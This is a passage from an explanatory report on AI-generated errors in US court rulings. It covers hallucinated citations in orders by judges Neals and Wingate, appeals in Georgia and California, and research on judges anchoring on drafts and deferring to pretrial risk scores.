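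Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July with a note in the docket (the court's official list of filings and orders in a case) that the court had entered it in error. In late August he filed a corrected opinion and again declined to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports. The unchanged result does not prove that the errors were harmless, because Neals had already denied the motion once.

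In October Neals explained the episode in a letter to the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts, who passed it on to Grassley. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorisation and that chambers had released the decision through "human error". The intern had not disclosed the use, which broke both the chambers' policy and the law school's. Neals added that withdrawing the decision quickly had avoided irreparable harm to the parties. He has since put in writing a ban on clerks and interns using AI when drafting opinions or orders, and every opinion goes through several levels of review.

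### Mississippi: an early draft

On 20 July 2025 Henry T. Wingate, a federal trial judge in southern Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can consider the case more fully. It blocked House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors that an appeal court later found in the order. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials in roles in which the plaintiffs had not sued them. It stated, without evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes. It attributed to the law four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law's text. It also cited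 sworn statements by four people who, the appeal court wrote, "may not even exist".

The state's lawyers raised the errors on 22 July. The next day the court removed the order from the docket and posted a corrected version with the original date. The state then asked the court to restore the original and mark it as superseded. On 1 August the court refused and called the errors "clerical".

Grassley also wrote to Wingate, who replied on 21 October. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, as a drafting assistant to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The docket identifies the parties and lists the sworn statements, so the draft was wrong about the material the clerk had wanted to summarise. Wingate said his chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, but that someone had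 docketed this early draft without them. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight" but did not explain how the draft came to be posted.

He also defended the word "clerical", saying he had meant that his chambers had failed to confirm certain information and that the core legal reasoning was sound. That defence is plausible for a wrong name in the list of plaintiffs but much weaker for the misquoted statute, because a judge assessing whether a law is constitutional has to know what the law forbids.

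Even the corrected order cited a decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly from the federal appeal court for Virginia and neighbouring states. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors the state complained of in its motion: wrong parties, misquotations of the law, unsupported facts and the four unknown people. The list does not include an invented case. The chambers seem to have corrected the errors the state found without checking the rest of the order, although a simple lookup catches this kind of error.

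Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the law blocked while the case continued. On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that Judge Jerry E. Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". Smith added that the trial court, or "being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The Fifth Circuit considers reassignment an extraordinary step and rarely orders it.

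The opinion does not establish that fabrications alone can overturn an injunction. Smith also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court decisions. The false material Smith listed came from the restraining order and its replacement, while the appeal was against the later injunction. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contained the result. The panel left the law's constitutionality to the new judge, but the state can enforce the law in the meantime.

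### Georgia: an order from a party's lawyer

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the invented cases in the ruling came from a lawyer. A husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and obtained a final decree after notifying his wife by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case because this notice had been improper. *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) recounts that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited fictitious cases in opposing her, and that the trial court's order rejecting the request contained two of them. Lynch appears to have drafted the order too. Willison (2025) quotes the legal journalist Joe Patrice, who said invented cases can enter a ruling this way when a busy or apathetic judge "rubberstamps one side's proposed order".

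The wife pointed out the fictitious cases when she appealed. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided on 30 June 2025, the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch (Watkins, 2025). Grassley's inquiry covered only the two federal judges, so it produced no letter explaining how the Georgia judge came to sign the order.

### How the errors got in

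The kinds of error differ with the task. The intern in New Jersey and the lawyer in Georgia were doing legal research, and their work introduced false quotations, misreported outcomes and invented decisions. The Mississippi clerk wanted a summary of the case file, and most of the resulting errors were about the parties and the evidence. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a check designed for legal research will miss many of the errors in a summary.

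The routes also differ in who could have caught the error before the ruling took effect. In both federal cases, the false material came from inside the judge's chambers, where the parties couldn't see it. In Georgia, the fictitious cases were in a brief, so both the wife's side and the judge could have checked them before the judge signed the ruling. That route should be safer, but the error took longer to correct. A large law firm and a state's lawyers got the two federal rulings withdrawn within a day of complaining, while the Georgia wife had to win an appeal.

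The new rules in the two federal chambers would not work equally well against each route by which errors enter rulings. Neals's ban covers his clerks and interns, but an intern had already broken a policy, and the ban does not stop a lawyer from submitting an invented case in a proposed order. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it. This rule catches invented cases whatever their source, because staff cannot print them from Westlaw. The reviewer can also compare quotations with the printed text. Catching wrong parties and unsupported facts still depends on the second clerk checking the case file.

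Both judges said their existing review processes had been skipped. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* notes that neither explained why. It is therefore unclear whether those reviews would have caught the errors. There is reason to doubt it, because Wingate's corrected order contained an invented case even though his chambers issued it after learning that the first version was unreliable.

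### Rulings of 2026

Several rulings in 2026 contained invented cases or quotations, mostly because a judge adopted a lawyer's text. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a former couple disputed custody of a dog named Kyra. Munoz's lawyer cited cases that did not exist, and the judge let Munoz keep the dog. Torres's lawyer then drafted the written order and copied in the fictitious cases, and the judge signed it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The California law firm AALRR notes in *A plaintiff, a defendant and a judge walk into an AI trap* that neither the parties nor the court had verified the cited cases. An order drafted by the losing side would normally be more reliable, since that side has every reason to read it critically.

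Torres first raised the problem while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because his lawyer missed a deadline. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports that on 5 March 2026 the California Court of Appeal held that the trial court had erred by relying "in material part on fictional cases", but upheld the order anyway. Torres had forfeited the objection because his side had written the order and not objected in time.

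Another division of the same court ruled differently in *H.C. v. Contreras* on 28 May. A trial judge had found for a man accused of abusing his son and had included bogus citations from his side in her ruling, although she had been warned about them. The appeal judges reversed, holding that she had "without doubt" abused her discretion (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*). The two results are consistent because the trial judge in *Contreras* knew about the problem before she ruled, while in *Torres Campos* the party who complained had put the fictitious cases into the order himself.

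The problem recurred twice in Georgia's courts. According to Charlotin, the state's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* on 5 May and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In June the Court of Appeals of Georgia found hallucinated authority in another order that a plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted, and called it "regrettable". Berman (2026) comments in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that a court signing such an order is nothing new.

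Charlotin's database also lists cases outside the United States. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on four nonexistent decisions and a nonexistent scholarly work. India's Supreme Court is examining an order by a company tribunal in Mumbai that opened insolvency proceedings against a firm. The lawyer for a suspended director said that all but two of the Supreme Court judgments the order cited were impossible to verify, and the Court ordered an affidavit listing them. It is still only alleged that the tribunal's order was prepared using AI.

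These remedies depend heavily on who objected and when, and *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (Mixon, 2026) argues that they should not. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, wants invented authority to lead to reversal every time, without any inquiry into whether it affected the result. His title refers to a doctrine, named after a drunken driver who still finds the way home, that lets an appeal court uphold a correct result that a judge reached for the wrong reasons. Mixon objects that a court cannot review reasoning based on invented authority. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a Fifth Circuit judge raised a related doubt at the hearing in the Mississippi case, asking whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

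*Torres Campos*, decided a month after Mixon's article, is a hard case for his rule of automatic reversal. The rule would have given a new hearing to the side that drafted the faulty order, and it would give lawyers who expect to lose a reason to leave an invented case in place as grounds for a later reversal. It would also make the innocent winner pay for a second hearing even when a real case supports the same point. But the forfeiture rule leaves standing a judgment whose stated reasons are partly fictional. A court could avoid both results by rejecting the careless party's appeal while asking the trial judge to issue corrected reasons.

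Lawyers and judges also face different consequences. Robinson observes that lawyers who file invented citations risk fines and referral to the bar, whereas the Fifth Circuit's opinion imposed no sanction on Wingate. Grassley had argued that judges deserve a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. But appeal courts usually act on the ruling rather than the judge, and the United States handles judicial discipline through a separate process.

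### Taking a faulty ruling off the docket

In the Mississippi case the parties also disputed what should happen to the original order. Grassley asked both judges to put their first versions back on the docket so the public could see what the courts had done. Wingate refused. He wrote that a flawed opinion would confuse readers and that he did not want people, including litigants without lawyers, to think they could cite it. The clerk's office was keeping a copy, and another was available as an exhibit to a later motion. Neals gave a similar reason for removing his ruling, according to heise online.

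The worry about later citation is reasonable, because lawyers and legal databases copy rulings quickly. But the state had asked for the original to be restored as a superseded order, and that label would have warned readers without hiding the text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar practice already in use on Westlaw, which puts a notice near the top of a case that cites hallucinated authority within a day or two of the case entering its database. If a reader found an old copy of the removed order elsewhere, the copy would carry no such warning.

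Wingate and the Fifth Circuit also disagreed about how open the replacement had been. Wingate wrote that docket entries recorded the removal and the new version, and that no policy required a notice that the substance had changed. Smith objected that the court had given no explanation and had backdated the new order. He wrote that the appeal judges were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached the original to a motion, because Wingate had removed it from public access. The docket entries recorded the replacement, but the appeal judges needed the original text to see what had gone wrong, and an appeal court should not have to depend on a party's exhibit to get it.

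### How common the fault is

Most known cases of hallucinated legal material involve people who appear before courts. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that Charlotin's database of such cases held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involved others, including judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. The total has grown quickly from the 168 cases Willison recorded at the start of July 2025.

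The database can name more than one user for an entry, so the group of 20 is not a count of judges. *Contreras*, for example, appears under both "Lawyer" and "Judge". Of the fifty most recent decisions in the database in early May 2026 and the fifty most recent at the end of that month, Charlotin lists four under a judge or an arbitrator. Two of those four also name a lawyer or prosecutor, and one is the unconfirmed Indian allegation. A hundred entries from one spring are too few to support an overall rate, but errors in rulings are clearly a small part of the total.

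Judges' own rulings may account for a larger share of invented cases and quotations than the database suggests, because it covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing reference. A judge who quietly replaces an order produces no such discussion. Neals's docket entry recorded only that the court had entered his opinion in error, and neither he nor Wingate explained the part AI had played until a senator asked.

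Some cases are also probably missing because nobody noticed the errors. In Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, Peter Henderson, who runs a Princeton laboratory on law and AI, said that a few hallucinated citations probably go overlooked because the opposing side is generally the one to flag them. He did not think that cases like the Georgia divorce happened every day. The parties have less reason to look for errors in rulings. The winner gains nothing by exposing a fault in a favourable ruling, and the loser may lack the money to appeal or the training to notice. In *Torres Campos*, two lawyers and a judge missed the fictitious cases. False quotations and misdescribed cases are even harder to spot, and a reader who finds one may attribute it to ordinary carelessness.

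The split between state and federal entries also suggests that cases are missing. In June 2026, UNC Law Library found about 720 federal cases and about 340 state cases in Charlotin's data that discussed hallucinated authority. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, but many of their trial rulings never reach a searchable database. The Georgia and California orders became known because someone appealed.

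Lawyers and judges misquoted cases long before chatbots, so a count of rulings with false citations would include some purely human mistakes. The database also sometimes includes decisions in which a court only implied that AI was responsible. Vaquill found that the tool was listed as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers and as "Unidentified" in another 145. Nobody has checked a random sample of rulings from before and after chatbots became common to measure the difference in false citations.

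## Anchoring on a machine-written first draft

A chatbot's draft can change a judgment even if it contains no invented cases, because the judge reads it before settling on an answer. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A first number, answer or draft draws a later judgement towards itself, even when it carries no information about the case. Judges already encounter many anchors, such as the sum a claimant demands or the sentence a prosecutor asks for. The parties hear each other's demands and can argue against them, but they usually do not see a draft the judge requested from a chatbot.

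### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers show a high number to one group and a low number to another, then ask both groups the same question. The anchoring index compares the gap between the groups' answers with the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors did.

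The best-known legal example comes from Germany. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reported that irrelevant numbers influenced the sentences that legal professionals chose. Englich describes two of the experiments in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months and were told that the number was random. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to show three or nine. Although 79% of the junior lawyers said that the number was irrelevant to their sentence, those who threw nine gave longer sentences than those who threw three.

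The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives averages for the dice experiment in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotosaurus. Participants who threw a nine chose 8 months on average, and those who threw a three chose 5. The index is (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5, meaning the average sentences differed by half as much as the dice. Because Kahneman rounded to whole months, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67. He also describes the participants as experienced judges, but Englich, who ran the experiment, says they were junior lawyers.

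Experienced judges took part in an earlier study that Englich and Mussweiler published in 2001. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. The judges knew that the student had no legal expertise. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the judges' sentences still differed by almost 8 months. That is about 36% of the 22-month gap between the demands, or an anchoring index of 0.36. According to Englich, experienced judges across this series of studies were as biased as junior lawyers, and differed from them only in feeling more certain of their sentences.

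### Experiments with judges

The German groups were small, with 39 to 52 people in each of the 2006 experiments. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports experiments with more than 600 trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, and summarises the researchers' earlier experiments. The judges read invented cases at training conferences, and the researchers varied one detail between groups.

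In one of the earlier experiments, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured man. Half of them first ruled on a frivolous motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Nearly all rejected the motion. This group then awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000. Because the experiment used only one anchor, its effect can be measured from the average award of the judges who didn't see it. The anchor moved the average award almost a third of the way towards $75,000: (1,249,000 − 882,000) ÷ (1,249,000 − 75,000) ≈ 0.31.

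Legal instructions to ignore a number did little to reduce its effect on judges. Judges who learned what a claimant had demanded in settlement talks shifted their awards towards that demand, although the materials included a reminder that the rules of evidence barred its use. Bankruptcy judges set a higher interest rate on a loan when they knew that the original rate was 21%, although the materials stated that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant.

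An experiment with judges in Ohio shows a weakness of the index. In the case, a teacher who had lost his right arm mentioned during his testimony an award he had seen on a court television show. Judges who read that the award was $150,000 gave a median of $500,000, while those who read that it was $10 million gave a median of $1 million. The median award doubled, but the index is only 0.05 because the anchors were so far apart. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much an anchor matters to the losing party, and the size of the change has to be reported with it. The effect of the high figure was uncertain, since it disappeared in one of the two statistical analyses.

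A judge's own earlier decision can also act as an anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues asked three groups of judges to sentence two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a lighter crime (a threat with an unloaded gun, or an assault). Only the order of the two cases varied. The table gives average sentences in years, and the Dutch figures include suspended sentences.

| Judges | Lighter crime, first | Lighter crime, after manslaughter | Manslaughter, first | Manslaughter, after lighter crime |
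|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| Arizona | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Dutch | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

In every group, judges punished the lighter crime more severely if they had just sentenced the manslaughter defendant. The reverse effect, a shorter manslaughter sentence after sentencing for the lighter crime, was statistically significant only among the military judges, who were new to the job.

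These findings may not fully apply to real courtrooms. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that most of their earlier anchors could have conveyed some information, and that the dice in the German study were so strange that judges might not have taken the task seriously. Evidence from actual cases is mixed. In Maryland, mistakes on sentencing forms produced wrong recommendations, and judges' sentences partly followed them. But researchers who watched recordings of real American juries concluded that the danger of lawyers' demands anchoring jurors had been overstated.

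### The pooled evidence

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled the results of 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect was 0.91 when comparing people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one, and 0.58 when comparing people who saw any anchor with people who saw none.

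Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates such averages. When Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this, the two figures fell to 0.62 and 0.40. The correction is uncertain because the method works poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it probably does here. Still, the effect remained clear. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering all fields, also found a large effect after allowing for publication bias, but it found weak or no effects for numbers that people just happen to see.

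About a quarter of the participants in the legal studies were lawyers, judges or law students. They anchored slightly less than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance. Irrelevant anchors also had substantial effects, though perhaps smaller than those of relevant anchors.

### From a number to a draft

All these experiments used numbers, and none gave a judge a written draft. How far their results apply to drafts depends partly on why anchors work, and psychologists disagree about that. One theory holds that an anchor distorts only the scale on which people answer. In an experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, people who had just guessed a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but not of its height. If this theory fully explains anchoring, a chatbot that proposes five years may change the number of years a judge imposes but not the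 judge's view of the crime. A draft without numbers would then have little anchoring effect.

According to the rival theory, selective accessibility, people who consider whether an anchor might be right look for facts that fit it, and these facts are still prominent in their minds when they form their own answer. A draft that argues for an outcome already contains such facts. On this theory, it could influence findings as well as figures, and might do so more strongly than a bare number.

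Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither theory. They note research in which higher demands for damages raised awards without making the harm seem worse, as the first theory predicts. Englich cites some of the same research as showing that higher demands also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury. A judge would have to address causation in the text of a judgment, so this second result is a reason to worry about drafts without numbers.

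A chatbot's draft typically proposes an outcome, an order of issues and a choice of facts. The experiments apply most directly to numerical outcomes, such as damages, prison terms or child support. If the anchoring index were 0.5 for drafts too, two judges whose chatbots proposed two and four years for the same offence would impose sentences a year apart. A judge who distrusts chatbots might still be influenced, since a computer science student's demand and a throw of the dice both affected sentences in the experiments.

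Many outcomes, such as whether to dismiss a claim, are not numbers, so anchoring cannot be measured by how far a judge moves towards the draft. An experiment could instead give half the judges a draft ruling for the claimant and half an equally good draft for the defendant. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second ruled for the claimant, the choice of draft would have made a difference of 15 percentage points. A third group without a draft would show whether one draft had influenced judges more than the other. The experiment would also need to vary when judges saw the draft, because the main practical question is whether it influences them less once they have formed a view.

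The order of issues can matter because a judgment may never reach the later ones. If a draft first finds that a claimant sued too late, it can stop there, and the judge may not think hard about whether the claim was good. The sentencing experiment shows that an earlier decision can affect a later one even when they are unrelated. Issues within a single case are often connected, so some influence between them is proper.

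The choice of facts may be the hardest part of a draft to correct. A judge who sees a wrong figure can change it, but a judge who reads only the draft can't notice an omitted fact, and one who reads the whole file may still miss it. An omitted fact is a problem of missing information rather than of anchoring, but the two can combine if the draft's outcome seems right because the facts against it are absent.

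The effect may also be smaller than the experiments suggest. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or fail to appear in court, and finds that they have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review excludes document generation, and a risk score differs from a draft because the judge still has to decide what follows from it and explain why. But the review shows that sitting judges do not automatically accept every score a machine gives them.

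An anchor can also be useful. If a draft's proposed award reflects what courts have given for similar injuries, moving towards it makes awards more consistent, and Rachlinski and colleagues recommend showing judges meaningful figures for this reason. But the benefit depends on the draft being right. If many judges used the same chatbot and it regularly proposed too much, their awards would be consistently too high, and comparing the judges with one another would not reveal the error.

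### Writing as a test of reasoning

A machine-written draft may also remove a check on the judge's reasoning, because writing out the reasons for a decision can expose gaps in them. Suppose a judge intends to dismiss a claim as filed too late. To write the judgment, the judge has to state when the time limit began to run, and finds that the only evidence for that date is a letter the claimant denies receiving. The judge must now decide whether the letter arrived, and may have to abandon the planned result. A chatbot's draft could simply state the date, and the judge would then have to doubt that sentence to discover the problem.

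Lord Justice Henry remarked that having to give reasons concentrates the mind, but the evidence for this is mixed. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research in which people who had to explain their choices were less susceptible to anchors. But when they asked administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, to explain their awards, the explanations did not reduce the effect of an irrelevant figure. That experiment concerned damages for mental anguish, where no chain of steps leads to one correct sum, so a judge can write a sound paragraph justifying either $6,000 or $50,000. Writing is more likely to expose a mistake when the result depends on a particular rule and a disputed fact, as in the example of the missed deadline. The experiment did not test such a case.

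Judges can also write reasons that do not describe how they decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report research on American trademark cases, in which courts use tests of up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Only the similarity of the marks and how closely related the goods were appeared to drive the results. If judges can discuss thirteen factors in an opinion when only two determined the decision, writing is at best a partial test of their reasoning.

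Another objection is that many judges gave up this test long ago, because their clerks write the first drafts. A judge who lightly edits a clerk's draft does skip the hard part, as does one who lightly edits a chatbot's (whether either has wrongly delegated the decision is a separate question). But a clerk who tries to write the paragraph about the deadline meets the same difficulty and can tell the judge that the planned result does not work. Drafting therefore still tests the result, if the clerk is willing to report bad news.

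A chatbot can also have difficulty justifying a result, but it will often write a fluent paragraph for whichever result the judge requested. The judge could restore part of the test that drafting provides by asking the chatbot to identify the weakest step and the evidence for it, then checking that evidence in the file. The judge loses the most when a clerk uses the chatbot and passes on the draft as ordinary work, because the judge then relies on a test that nobody in chambers has carried out.

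### Deciding before reading the draft

The simplest remedy is for the judge to record a provisional view before opening the draft. The American judge Mark Bennett has proposed something similar for sentencing guidelines, whose recommended ranges can act as anchors. A judge would consider the offence and the offender, settle on a tentative sentence and only then consult the guidelines. A judge using a chatbot would first write a short note stating the likely result, the facts it depends on, the issues in the order the judge would take them and, if needed, an amount. If the final judgment differed from the note, the judge could add a sentence explaining why.

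A reliably time-stamped note in the court's file would also be better evidence that the judge decided first than the text of the judgment was in the Colombian case. It is harder to say whether the parties should be able to see the note, because judges may be less candid if they expect to have to defend their notes on appeal.

The remedy has a drawback, because judges' own first answers can also anchor them, as the experiment with two defendants showed. A judge who writes down a hasty view may cling to it even when the draft contains a good point against it, which is a real loss if the chatbot is often right. Anchoring on the judge's own view is still preferable in one respect, since the parties are entitled to the assigned judge's view of the case. The judge should write the note only after reading the file, so the chatbot can save time on writing but not on reading.

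### Drafts on both sides and other remedies

A judge could instead ask for two drafts, one for each side. Court procedure already relies on competing arguments, and Rachlinski and colleagues expect competing figures to steady awards, but the pooled evidence is less clear. Among studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found a smaller effect when an opposing number was present (0.40 versus 0.63). Among studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with an opposing number (1.18 versus 0.84), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons rest on few studies.

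Two drafts also need to be independent. Englich reports that defence lawyers moved their own proposed sentences towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. A chatbot that writes both drafts in the same conversation may similarly shift the second towards the first. Using separate conversations with the same file and opposite instructions would avoid this. The judge will still read one draft first, so varying which side comes first would at least keep the order from always favouring the same kind of party.

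Using a second model to grade the draft raises the same problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores from an earlier evaluation influence language models used as evaluators. Neither a warning nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the effect in the numerical task used to test them. The second model should therefore receive the draft and the file without the first model's assessment of its own work.

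Rachlinski and colleagues report that warnings do little for people either. They also tried giving the Ohio judges a newspaper article about three real awards that appeal courts had upheld, which were $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for a lost leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for paralysis with severe brain damage. Judges who read it gave the same median award, $1 million, whether or not they had seen the $10 million figure. But those who had seen the $150,000 figure still gave a lower median of $750,000, and the article raised awards overall because the comparisons had become anchors themselves.

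It may be more effective to keep the anchor out of the draft. Some judges already prefer bench memos without their clerks' views on the merits, and a judge can likewise ask a chatbot for the issues, each side's best argument and the relevant pages of the record, with no recommended result. Where the law requires an amount, the draft can leave a blank. This removes the proposed outcome, which the experiments suggest is the most dangerous part, but the chatbot still chooses the issues and the facts. The judge has to check those against the parties' briefs, since each party has a reason to mention what the other would leave out.

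## Deference to machine recommendations

A judge may also follow a machine deliberately. Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without weighing it oneself. Anchoring affects even people who think the source is worthless, as the experiment with loaded dice showed, but people defer only when they think the source is more reliable than they are or when following it seems safer.

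Deference can be reasonable when the source has a good record. A judge accepts a laboratory's blood-alcohol reading without repeating the test because the laboratory has been accurate on earlier samples. Trust in a program needs similar evidence that it usually answers the same kind of question correctly. Failing to check a program's work is a separate fault. A busy judge may sign a chatbot's draft unread without believing that the chatbot knows the law better. A careful judge may also look up every case in a chatbot's memo and still adopt its conclusion only because the chatbot reached it.

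Courts have reason to worry about both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors that one would otherwise have caught. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine advice that would have improved the decision.

### Why a 70% match may mean little

Counting how often judges' decisions match a program's recommendations says little about deference. Suppose that a program recommends releasing 80% of arrested people, and a judge who has never seen its output also releases 80%. Even if the two pick their cases with no connection to each other, they will agree on release in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and on detention in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), a match of 68%. In practice they will agree more often, since both look at the same criminal record. A better measure subtracts the agreement that would have occurred anyway:

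influence = match rate when the judge sees the recommendation − match rate when the judge does not

Two judges may each match the program 70% of the time, when one would have matched it 68% of the time unaided and the other 45%. The program's influence is then 2 percentage points on the first judge and 25 on the second. Deference accounts for only part of this influence, because the measure also includes judges who found the recommendation persuasive on its merits. The measure is also a net figure, so if the recommendation wins over some judges and leads others to disagree, the two effects partly cancel out.

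Influence is good or bad depending on the advice. For a yes-or-no decision, its effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × extra following of right advice) − (share that is wrong × extra following of wrong advice)

If 80% of a program's advice is right, and seeing it makes judges 10 percentage points more likely to follow right and wrong advice alike, their accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. If only half the advice is right, the same increase in deference leaves accuracy unchanged. Judges who can tell good advice from bad could become more accurate even with a mediocre program.

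### The trial in Dane County

The best court evidence concerns pretrial risk scores, which are much simpler than language models. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of such a score's effect on judges in a working court. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit cash or may leave on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

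Court staff calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below are calculated from its case counts.

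| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required no cash when the formula recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Judge required cash when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge required cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, give or take about 4 points. The judge would have disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but in these data 70% is the match rate for cases in which the judge did not see it.

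The last row of the table shows that the judge required cash about equally often with and without the recommendation, so the recommendation mainly changed who had to pay. Imai and colleagues found some signs of this, with the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men whom the score rated as risky, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead estimate the difference between the two groups' error rates, which they can do without knowing either rate. People were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same share of each would have behaved well on a signature bond, and that unknown share cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The study found no significant difference. Taken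 at face value, this means the extra agreement was with right advice about as often as with wrong advice. Following every recommendation would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would have behaved well on a signature bond.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments, run outside the courtroom, in which participants judged legal cases from testimony, either before or after seeing an AI assessment that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the assessment was wrong, those who had judged first came closer to what the testimony indicated. When it was right, those who saw it first seemed to do better in one experiment, but the larger and more sensitive one found no significant difference. This supports recording a provisional view before opening a chatbot's draft, since judging first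 protected participants from bad advice and they may have lost little of the benefit of good advice.

### When judges overrule the score

Judges often overrule risk scores, and most of them seem to do it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The judge in Dane County was also more willing to overrule harsh advice. The recommendations still influenced the city's judges, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detention.

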